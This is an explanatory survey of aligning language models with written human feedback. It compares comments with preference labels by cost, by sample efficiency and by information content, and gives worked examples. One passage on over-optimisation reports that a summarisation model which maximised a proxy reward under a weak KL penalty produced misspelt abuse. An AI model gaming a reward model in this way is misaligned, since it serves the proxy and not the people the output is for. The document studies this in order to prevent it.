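# Data-efficient alignment of language models with human feedback in natural language

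## Preference labels, written comments and how models are trained on them

A large language model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers so that it does what its developers and users intend, a goal called alignment. The judgement is usually a preference label, which records which of two outputs a judge prefers but not why. A judge who rejects an answer can often also explain, in ordinary language, what is wrong with it and how to fix it. Such a written comment on a model's output is called language feedback.

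Researchers working on data-efficient alignment with language feedback study how to train a model on written comments, and whether this takes fewer human judgements than training on labels, scores or answers that people write themselves. A method is more data-efficient if it needs less human feedback, counted in samples, hours or money, to reach a given quality. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and still found it unclear how to collect and use human feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias.

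### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in a prompt and produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

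where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. There a policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. For a language model the action is the answer, so the policy is simply the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, and with them these probabilities.

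Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to change how a language model responds. People write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the demonstrations more probable. This requires people who can write good answers, and the demonstrations don't address the model's own mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

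Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons to the demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 to train agents to play Atari video games, and researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019 (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Most later work builds on the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this recipe in three steps.

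They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Hired labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference label. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that replaces the human judgement. In the last step, which used no human labels, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

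The link between labels and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal quality, the chance that a judge prefers the first is 50%, and if the first answer's quality is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Training the reward model means choosing weights that make the judges' preferences as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss to minimise is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$.

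The method became famous because labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A preference label records only which output a labeller thought was better, and it is weak evidence even of that output's superiority, since pairs of labellers who produced the training data agreed only about 73% of the time.

A reward model has seen only a limited number of comparisons, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. In the last step of RLHF developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

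$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

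$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over answers drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the reference model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

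Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the same example gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Lambert explains that, in the direction RLHF uses, the penalty is large when the trained model puts probability on answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. The opposite direction penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the other distribution, which is closer to what one wants when training one model to imitate another.

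OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) shows why the penalty is needed. The researchers trained summarisation models with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, even though the models were still being optimised for a higher predicted reward. When the penalty was weak enough, the model summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics as a string of misspelt abuse. Over-optimisation means that, past a certain point in training, the proxy's score keeps rising while the score from the judge it stands in for falls.

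Two later algorithms recur throughout work on language feedback. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This works because the reward can be written in terms of the policy $\pi$ that best solves the penalised problem above, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers.

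Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning, but it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The group's average replaces the additional network that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs to estimate the expected reward.

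All three methods use very little information about each answer. They usually treat an answer of several hundred words as a single action, with one number or one comparison for the whole answer.

### One faulty program and four kinds of feedback

A small example from Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, makes the difference between kinds of feedback concrete. The task comes from a collection of beginner-level Python problems, and asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty program reads:

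```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The faulty program sorts the list and adds the first three entries, whatever their sign. The prompt includes one worked test, a list of seven positive numbers whose three lowest are 7, 10 and 20, and the program returns the expected result of 37. The fault appears only when the list contains a zero or a negative number. For -5, 0, 2, 3 and 8, the program returns -3 instead of 13.

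Chen and colleagues pair this program with a written comment. It points out that the code adds the smallest three numbers and not the smallest three positive ones, and ends: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The corrected program has one additional line before the sort:

```python
lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

| Feedback | What it contains for this program | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
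| Pass/fail mark | Fail, provided that some test includes a zero or a negative number | Where the fault lies and what would mend it |
| Preference label | Another program is better than this one | Which difference between the two mattered, and whether the better one is correct |
| Written comment | The fault, its cause and the condition that a correct program must meet | How to write the change in Python |
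| Corrected program | One working solution, close to the original | Why the new line is there, and which other tasks call for something similar |

A pass/fail mark is cheap once tests exist, but it depends on them entirely. With the worked test alone, the faulty program would pass.

The preference label has a different weakness, which is that it can reinforce a faulty program. If the second program drops negative numbers but keeps zeros, a careful judge would rightly prefer it, and training on that label would raise the probability of a program that still fails on any list containing a zero. The label also does not separate the change that mattered from incidental differences, such as a new variable name or a longer explanation. A model can learn the reason for the preference only from many pairs in which the incidental differences vary and the reason stays the same.

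The comment gives the reason immediately, which is the basic argument for its efficiency. However, only a learner that can connect the word "disregard" with a filter on a list can use that reason. Supervised fine-tuning can copy the corrected program token by token without this reading ability, but the program doesn't state the principle.

### The forms of language feedback

Written comments on model outputs come in several forms, and methods differ in which of them they can use.

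The simplest kind of written comment is a critique, which describes the strengths or faults of one output. The person writing it needs to see only one answer, whereas a preference label compares two. A score, such as 3 out of 7, also rates a single answer and makes it easy to rank many answers, but it doesn't show how to improve them. A critique is easier to give than a demonstration, because a person can see that a program mishandles negative numbers without being able to write it correctly. Chen and colleagues assume that describing a fault is often less work than repairing it, since a repair can also involve restructuring the code, consulting documentation and testing. For a one-line fix like the one above, a critique presumably saves little work.

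A critique is harder to train on than the older kinds of feedback. A model can learn to copy a demonstration, a preference label fits into the Bradley-Terry formula, and a score can serve directly as a reward. No comparable formula turns a critique such as "it needs to disregard negatives" into a change of weights. The critique first has to be translated into a form the model can be trained on, and much of the research proposes ways to do this.

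A revision helps turn a critique into training data. It is a new version of the output that takes the critique into account, written by the same person who wrote the critique or by a model that has the critique in its prompt. A model can imitate a revision as it would a demonstration, but the revision starts from the model's own attempt. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to make as few edits as possible, so that the revised program differs from the faulty one mainly where the fault was. Someone writing a demonstration normally doesn't see the model's attempt and may solve the problem in an entirely different way.

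Some feedback states a general rule, such as "When a task asks for positive numbers, leave out zero and negative ones", which applies to a whole family of programs. A preference label, score or demonstration belongs to one prompt, and the learner must infer any rule behind it. Written principles have had a role in training for some time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), cites Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model evaluates outputs against such principles. The difficulty with a rule is deciding where it applies, because a rule that is right for one kind of task can do harm in another.

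Finally, a user's next message can serve as feedback. Someone who ran the faulty program might write that it returns -3 for their list, ask for the same thing in other words, or say thanks and leave. Nobody has to pay an annotator for such a message, and it comes from the person the answer was meant to help. But the user writes it to get something done, whereas labels, scores and demonstrations collected for training are meant to teach the model. The message may contain no judgement of the previous answer, or a mistaken one.

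### Learning from replies before 2023

The idea of learning from people's replies is older than RLHF for language models. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) built tasks in which a learner answers questions about tiny stories (Mary went to the hallway, then to the kitchen; where is Mary?) and a teacher replies. In some of the ten variants, the teacher only confirmed or rejected the answer. In others, the reply contained the correct answer, a hint, or the fact that the learner had overlooked. Most variants also had a reward signal outside the text, because a learner that starts from nothing doesn't know that "yes" signals a better answer than "no".

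Weston's main proposal, forward prediction, does not need that signal. The learner trains to predict the teacher's reply to a given answer. To predict that the teacher will say "No, the answer is kitchen", it has to work out where Mary is, and it can use the same computation to answer the question. In some conditions the model learned to answer correctly without any reward. This result was striking, but the setting was very artificial, since the teacher's reactions came from six templates for approval and six for rejection. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) names the scripted teacher as a limitation of Weston's experiments. It also extends forward prediction from fixed datasets to a learner that keeps improving as it interacts with a simulator.

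Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, collected feedback from people instead of a script. Their chatbot estimated from each conversation whether its partner, a paid crowdworker, was satisfied. If so, the partner's next utterance became an example to imitate. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked "What should I have said instead?", and was later trained to predict the reply. Training on either kind of example improved its conversation, and training on both improved it most.

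In a random sample of 200 replies, 53% were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word, which makes them demonstrations. Another 24.5% included such a sentence within a suggestion, 8% offered several options, and only 14.5% were instructions, such as telling the chatbot to answer the question about having children. So even a direct request for feedback can produce different forms of it. The wording of the question probably matters a good deal, since this one was a request for a replacement and not for a reason.

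The chatbot also could not act on an instruction, because it chose its replies from 127,712 stored utterances and could not write a new one or revise an old one in response to a comment. Large pretrained models can do both. In 2020 OpenAI listed edits and explanations of why one output is better than another among the kinds of feedback it wanted to explore beyond comparisons. Two years later, Scheurer and colleagues used written feedback to train a summarisation model. As Chen and colleagues describe that work, people wrote feedback on a model's summaries, improved summaries were generated from the originals and the feedback, and the base model was trained on the improved summaries.

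A user can of course type a comment into a conversation and get a better answer straight away. Tayal and colleagues separate this use from training by how long the effect lasts: the comment improves one episode and leaves the weights as they were. For a lasting effect, the comment has to reach the weights, and researchers have tried five main routes:

- Imitate a revision: a person or a model rewrites the answer to take the comment into account, and the policy learns to produce the rewritten answer.
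- Learn to critique and revise: the model trains on the comments as well as the revisions, so that it can write both.
- Condition on the comment: the comment stays in the prompt while the model learns to produce or score answers, which makes it a feedback-conditioned model.
- Self-distil: the model learns to behave without the comment in its prompt as the same model does with it.
- Build a reward model: the comments shape a scorer that stands in for the person who wrote them, and the policy trains against its scores.

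## How data efficiency is measured and compared

Whether written comments save human effort compared with preference labels depends partly on how researchers measure effort. They count samples, hours, money and rollouts (the answers a model generates during training). A method can be more efficient by one measure and less efficient by another, so a claim such as "ten times more data-efficient" is incomplete without its unit.

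### Samples, hours, money and rollouts

Samples are the most common unit, probably because they are easy to count and don't depend on wages, but the work behind one sample varies widely. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of comments and edits from more than 7,000 annotators, three to five people commented on each answer and annotators from a separate pool then edited it, so one sample contains the work of at least four people. A preference label can involve just as many people. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair and justified their choice in one or two sentences, and the final label is the rounded average of the three judgements that agreed most.

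Some counts also leave out feedback that led to no usable result. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments for their final code model. They used 44 comments to train a second model that revises faulty programs, then gave that model comments on 128 further tasks. On 50 of those tasks, none of its revisions passed the tests, and the count excludes the comments on them. Including those comments brings the total to 172.

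Hours are a better measure of effort, but reading time complicates them. The annotators for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) needed an estimated 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading, a demonstration takes 6.5 minutes and a comparison takes 4. If the annotator reads the passage once and makes three comparisons, the average time per comparison falls to about 2.3 minutes. The advantage of reinforcement learning was easier to see when the researchers plotted their results against estimated human time.

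Measuring feedback in money also accounts for the higher pay of skilled annotators. Crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, were meant to earn about $15 an hour, whereas Chen and colleagues paid $23 for 27 minutes of work on a program, or about $51 an hour. Calendar time can also be a limit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 preference labels a week over roughly nine months.

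Rollouts use computing power rather than human effort, and methods often reduce one by using more of the other. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compares ordinary RLHF, which collects all its labels before training the policy, with an online version that updates the policy after every 64 labels. The online version generates 32 answers per label: 16 to the labelled prompt, two of which are shown to the judge, and 16 to a prompt that receives no label. The ordinary version generates about four. If the online version needs a tenth as many labels but eight times as many rollouts per label, it still generates 80% as many rollouts in total, so it mainly saves human effort.

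### Learning curves and matched performance

A learning curve plots the quality of the trained policy against the amount of feedback it received. Two such curves allow two comparisons. One can fix the amount of feedback and compare quality, or fix the quality and compare the amounts. Data efficiency concerns the second comparison. If $n_A(q)$ is the smallest amount of feedback with which method A reaches quality $q$, the matched-performance ratio of A over B is

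$$k(q) = \frac{n_B(q)}{n_A(q)}$$

and A reaches "the same quality with $k$ times fewer samples". Asghari and colleagues found that their best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, so $k$ is more than 10. They also expect one million labels to match one billion, a ratio of 1,000, but this is an extrapolation from curves that end at 200,000.

The ratio between the amounts of data two methods need depends on the target quality. If it were constant, their quality curves would have the same shape on a logarithmic data axis, with one shifted sideways, but most pairs of real curves don't look like that. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) plotted quality against dollars spent on preference data for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Human labels cost an estimated $1.30 per pair, while synthetic pairs, which one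 model wrote and another labelled, cost one or two cents each. On general helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data had little effect up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Synthetic data is therefore far more efficient for a modest target, but no amount of it will reach a target above its plateau. On summarisation, human data did not catch up at any budget tested.

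A learning curve can also fall before it rises. In the same study, an untrained Qwen-2.5-7B model won 41% of comparisons against reference summaries. After training on 230 human-labelled pairs it won 20%, after 6,000 it was back at 42%, and after 12,000 it won 53%. Anyone who stopped at 230 pairs would have concluded that human labels make the model worse. Research on written comments is open to the same mistake, because datasets of a few hundred samples are common and results are often reported at only one dataset size.

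### Performance gap recovered

Some studies report how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best achievable result:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{Q_{\text{method}} - Q_{\text{baseline}}}{Q_{\text{ceiling}} - Q_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the untrained policy scores 40, the best achievable policy scores 80 and the method under test scores 72, the method recovers 32 points of the 40-point gap, or 80%. If someone later shows that 90 is achievable, the gap grows to 50 points and the same 32 points are only 64% of it.

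Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 to study strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their version, in which the baseline is the weak supervisor's performance and the ceiling is that of a strong model trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid when the weak model outperforms the ceiling.

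Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, apply this measure to written comments. Their baseline is the policy before training, and their ceiling is the same policy after training directly on an expert's scores for up to roughly 100,000 outputs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the ceiling is 39 points above the baseline for short stories and 18 points above it for plans of alignment experiments, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. Ye and Benton set the ceiling by hand, stopping training where the outputs had begun to lose variety. Training against a weak grader that had never seen an expert comment recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for experiment plans, so the method should be compared with those results rather than with zero.

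A matched-performance ratio compares how many samples two methods need to reach the same performance. Ye and Benton report that one method recovers up to 35% of performance with 50 times fewer expert samples, which compares the samples used for part of the improvement with those used for all of it. Direct training on the expert's scores also passed the 35% mark, presumably well before its last sample, so the ratio at matched performance would be smaller than 50. This problem does not arise when a method recovers the whole gap, because both methods then reach the same performance.

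### When comments pay for themselves

Suppose that $n$ comments at a cost of $c$ each bring a policy to a certain quality, and that $m$ preference labels at a cost of $d$ each bring the same policy to the same quality. The comments cost $nc$ and the labels cost $md$, so the comments are cheaper only if

$$nc < md, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{m}{n} > \frac{c}{d}$$

Comments are more cost-effective than labels only when the matched-performance ratio exceeds the price ratio. If a comment takes three times as long as a label, it must replace more than three labels. The comparison should include fixed costs for both, such as writing instructions and training annotators, which matter most when the dataset is small.

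Published prices for preference labels come from various tasks and are based on different kinds of evidence. AlpacaFarm reports what its crowdworkers were paid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI and human labels, multiplies the length of an example by Google Cloud's annotation rate. Banerjee and colleagues divide another team's annotation bill by the number of samples that team collected. Two studies each timed labels and comments on the same task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used summaries of Reddit posts, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used long answers about a document.

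| Source | What the annotator did | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | Compared two answers | About 1 minute | $0.25 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Compared two answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Compared two answers | Not given | $0.67 (estimate) |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Compared two answers | Not given | $1.30 (estimate) |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Compared two summaries | 61.5 seconds | Not given |
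| Scheurer and colleagues | Commented on one summary | 182.5 seconds | Not given |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Wrote an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | Not given |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compared two long answers | 419 seconds | Not given |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compared them, marked passages and gave reasons | 455 seconds | Not given |
| Chen and colleagues | Commented on a program and corrected it | 27 minutes | $23 |

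The 195 comments with corrections that Chen and colleagues kept took about 88 hours and cost $4,485. The same amount would buy 17,940 labels at AlpacaFarm's price, so each comment with its correction would have to replace 92 labels to match them on cost. At $1.30 a label, it would buy 3,450, or about 18 per comment. The comments compare better when measured by time. In 88 hours, annotators could produce about 5,300 labels at one minute each, or 27 per comment, but only about 750 at the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, or 4 per comment.

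These ratios could be too high or too low. None of the labels concerns programs, which probably take longer to compare than chat answers. The 27 minutes also include correcting the program, which a method that needs only the comment could skip. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues set out to annotate one faulty program for each of about 321 tasks and kept 195 annotations. If the rejected annotations cost the same, the total was about $7,400, or $38 for each one kept.

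The two timed studies are more informative because they hold the task constant. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, a comment took three times as long as a label, so it would have to be as useful as three labels to justify the extra time. Writing a comment was only 13 seconds, or 7%, faster than writing an ideal summary from scratch, so the argument that criticising a summary is easier than writing one is weak for texts of at most 48 tokens. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, labelling with marked passages and reasons took only 9% longer than labelling alone.

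Much of this difference comes from reading time. If reading takes time $r$, choosing takes $a$ and explaining takes $b$, a label takes $r + a$ and a label with an explanation takes $r + a + b$. Explanations therefore add relatively little time when the material is long and the annotator has to study it anyway. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this reasoning to call short rationales the easiest written feedback to collect, since an annotator must already have compared the two answers. More elaborate explanations lose this advantage. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had annotators watch a replay of their own session and explain their decisions aloud. Of everything added to the bare judgements, these explanations most helped a model predict an annotator's later choices, but they took more effort to collect than the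 automatic logs of clicks and reading behaviour.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* put the price of a label from an AI model at $0.06 in 2023, and Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a synthetic helpfulness pair at about $0.01, including the conversation itself. One $23 comment costs as much as about 2,250 such pairs. But the break-even condition applies only if both kinds of feedback can reach the same quality, and labels that reflect a model's judgement may level off below what an expert's comments could achieve.

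### What can make a comparison unfair

The condition also assumes that $n$ and $m$ come from a fair experiment. Researchers often use expert feedback to choose between models or prompts but leave it out of the total. In one of Ye and Benton's methods, a grading instruction for the proxy reward model is based on the expert's comments on 10 outputs. Selecting the best of several candidate instructions takes expert judgements on another 800 or 960 outputs, and each check for over-optimisation takes 100 more. Ye and Benton count all of these judgements and say that they make up most of the budget. Counting only the comments used to write the instruction would make the method look far more efficient than it is.

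Asghari and colleagues count only training labels. For their ordinary RLHF baseline, they saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 labels, that means comparing about 20 versions, which would take about 20,000 extra judgements from real people, as many as the new algorithm's entire label budget. Leaving these judgements out favours the baseline. But the label counts also leave out the judgements used to tune all the algorithms by trial and error.

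A strong model that revises an output using a human comment can add knowledge that the comment did not contain. Scheurer and colleagues tested for this by asking a model to improve its summaries without any comment. Human evaluators preferred the revised summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when the model received a comment. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the model achieved about two thirds of the gain by itself. Without this control, the whole gain would appear to come from the annotators. As a different control, Chen and colleagues gave the model comments written about other programs, and its revisions passed the tests much less often.

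Comparisons between kinds of feedback sometimes also change the base model. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on revisions because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning of the instruction-following version. They used preference labels to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following version. The two results differ in the kind of feedback, the model that writes the summaries and the number of samples generated per final summary, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

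Judges may also reward length. When Scheurer and colleagues compared ways to choose among five revisions, human evaluators preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the revision chosen by a language model that checked whether it followed the comment. This weakness is therefore not limited to AI judges. Comments that ask for missing information, as 77% did in that study, tend to make revisions longer, so some of the apparent benefit may come from length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports win rates that control for length.

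An AI judge can share preferences with the model that produced the training data. Banerjee and colleagues used one model to label their synthetic pairs and another to evaluate the trained policies. They checked the evaluating model against two people on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but both people had co-written the paper, and they agreed on only 60% of the summarisation comparisons. Such a check could easily miss a stylistic preference shared by the two models.

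Finally, a model may stand in for the human annotator during training. Ye and Benton use a version of Claude Opus as their expert, so their study doesn't show how long a person would take to write the same comments. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and sample its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner's reward model assumes the same formula, so the assumption holds exactly in the experiment, which it would not for real people. AlpacaFarm provides evidence that such simplifications matter. Its simulated annotators produced over-optimisation mainly because the researchers had added noise to their labels, and 25% was the smallest share of flipped labels they tested that had this effect. A simulated annotator that is too consistent can make a method look safer and more efficient than it would be with people.

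### Labels, comments and corrections on the same dialogues

Few studies collect several kinds of feedback on the same outputs. An early one is *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with bots that search the internet, on tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. After each reply, the crowdworker marked it as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they described the problem in their own words and then chose a cause: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the cause, they supplied a better query, picked out the relevant part of the results or wrote a better reply.

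Xu and colleagues trained two bots with about three billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on each kind of feedback. They fine-tuned the bots on the corrections as ordinary demonstrations and, like Hancock and colleagues, trained them to predict the comments. They tried several methods for the binary labels, including reranking and DIRECTOR. In reranking, a reward model picks the best of several candidate replies. DIRECTOR is a model that predicts, for every possible next token, both how likely it is and whether it belongs in a good reply. Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained bots and judged each reply.

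| Feedback used | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-form comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual steps, such as the search | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Binary labels with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary labels with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Binary labels and corrections to steps with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

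Comments improved both BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, but less than corrected replies did. They helped about as much as binary labels on BlenderBot 2 and clearly less on SeeKeR. The most useful feedback identified the step that had failed and supplied a replacement for it, which suggests that locating a fault is valuable if the training method can use that information.

The same dialogues yielded different amounts of each kind of feedback. The first round of training data contains 38,523 bot replies, each with a binary label. Crowdworkers commented on the faults in 18,655 of them and wrote a complete replacement for 6,601. The corrected replies worked better than the comments with about a third as many items, although Xu and colleagues could also add the bot's good replies to that training set. They did not publish how long each kind of feedback took, so we can't use the break-even condition to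 determine which made the best use of crowdworkers' time.

The result also covers only one way of using comments, which is to train the bot to predict them. Predicting a comment doesn't show the bot how to write a better reply, and these bots did not revise their replies in response to comments. Xu and colleagues say that other algorithms might do better, and point to early work by Scheurer and colleagues. They also warn that their crowdworkers were paid, and that ordinary users might be put off by requests for detailed feedback.

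BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on data that included this feedback on a small model's mistakes. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size given only a few examples in its prompt. Such feedback can therefore still be useful for a much larger model, which spreads the cost of collecting it over more than one model.

### A timed comparison with a newer model

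CH-Wang and colleagues compared forms of feedback on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured annotation time. Annotators read two long answers to a question about a document. They marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, could add a comment, and then chose the better answer. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The same Llama model then rewrote each answer step by step, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each step yields a preference pair in which the later version counts as better.

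Four people judged the resulting policies in 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts. The researchers turned these judgements into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. The untrained model scored 1383, training on the annotators' choices between answers gave 1465, training on pairs of original and fully rewritten answers gave 1612, and training on all the single steps gave 1634. The 169-point lead of the single steps over the choices between answers corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points.

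The step-by-step method learned from 1,303 pairs and the others from 277. It still scored 1620 when the researchers cut its data to 277 pairs, so the number of pairs explains little of its lead. They calculate that their procedure produces pairs more than nine times faster than simple comparison, because one session yields about ten pairs instead of one, but they caution against simply counting pairs. The firmer result is that 9% more annotator time produced a clearly better policy.

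The study supports the whole procedure of marking and rewriting over simple choices, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the annotators' comments. The experiment did not test Llama rewriting its answers without the marked passages, although Scheurer and colleagues had found that a model's unaided revisions already improve on its first attempt. CH-Wang and colleagues mention feedback from the model itself as something they have not yet tried.

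## Why a comment can teach more than a score, and when it does not

One explanation for results like CH-Wang and colleagues' is that a comment carries more information than a label. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, while a score from 1 to 7 carries at most about 2.8. Unreliable judges reduce these amounts. If one answer in each pair is better and labellers make independent mistakes, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and a label then carries only about 0.36 bits.

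A written comment can show where an error is, which requirement the answer violates and how to fix it. It can also carry far more bits than a score, because even a short sentence is one of an enormous number of possible sentences. But much of that capacity goes into wording, and only the part that bears on what a good answer looks like can help a learner.

### Guessing a five-digit code

A guessing game shows how large the difference can be. A learner has to find a hidden five-digit code. There are 100,000 possible codes, so finding the right one takes 16.6 bits of information. If the only reply to each guess is "right" or "wrong", each "wrong" rules out only one code, so the learner needs about 50,000 guesses on average and may need 100,000. The first reply provides about 0.00018 bits on average, far below the one-bit limit for a two-way reply, because the learner can be almost certain in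 advance that it will be "wrong".

Now suppose a comment marks each digit as right or wrong. The learner can guess 00000, then 11111, and so on. After nine guesses it knows the place of every digit from 0 to 8, and any remaining position must contain a 9, so it finds the code by the tenth guess. The first comment provides about 2.3 bits of information, roughly 13,000 times as much as the bare reply. If the comment states the code, the learner needs only one more guess.

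The gap is this large because a right/wrong reply gives no credit for a partly correct code. A learner can do much better with preference labels. Suppose the judge prefers whichever of two codes has more correct digits, and may declare a tie. The learner can then compare codes that differ in only one position, such as one with a 0 there and one with a 1, and settle each digit in at most five comparisons, or 25 for the whole code. Comments on each digit are still more efficient, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10,000. Reinforcement learning on pass/fail marks is closer to the right/wrong game when the model almost never passes.

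### A formal version of the argument

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into theorems. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives text about it. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward it loses over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the best action.

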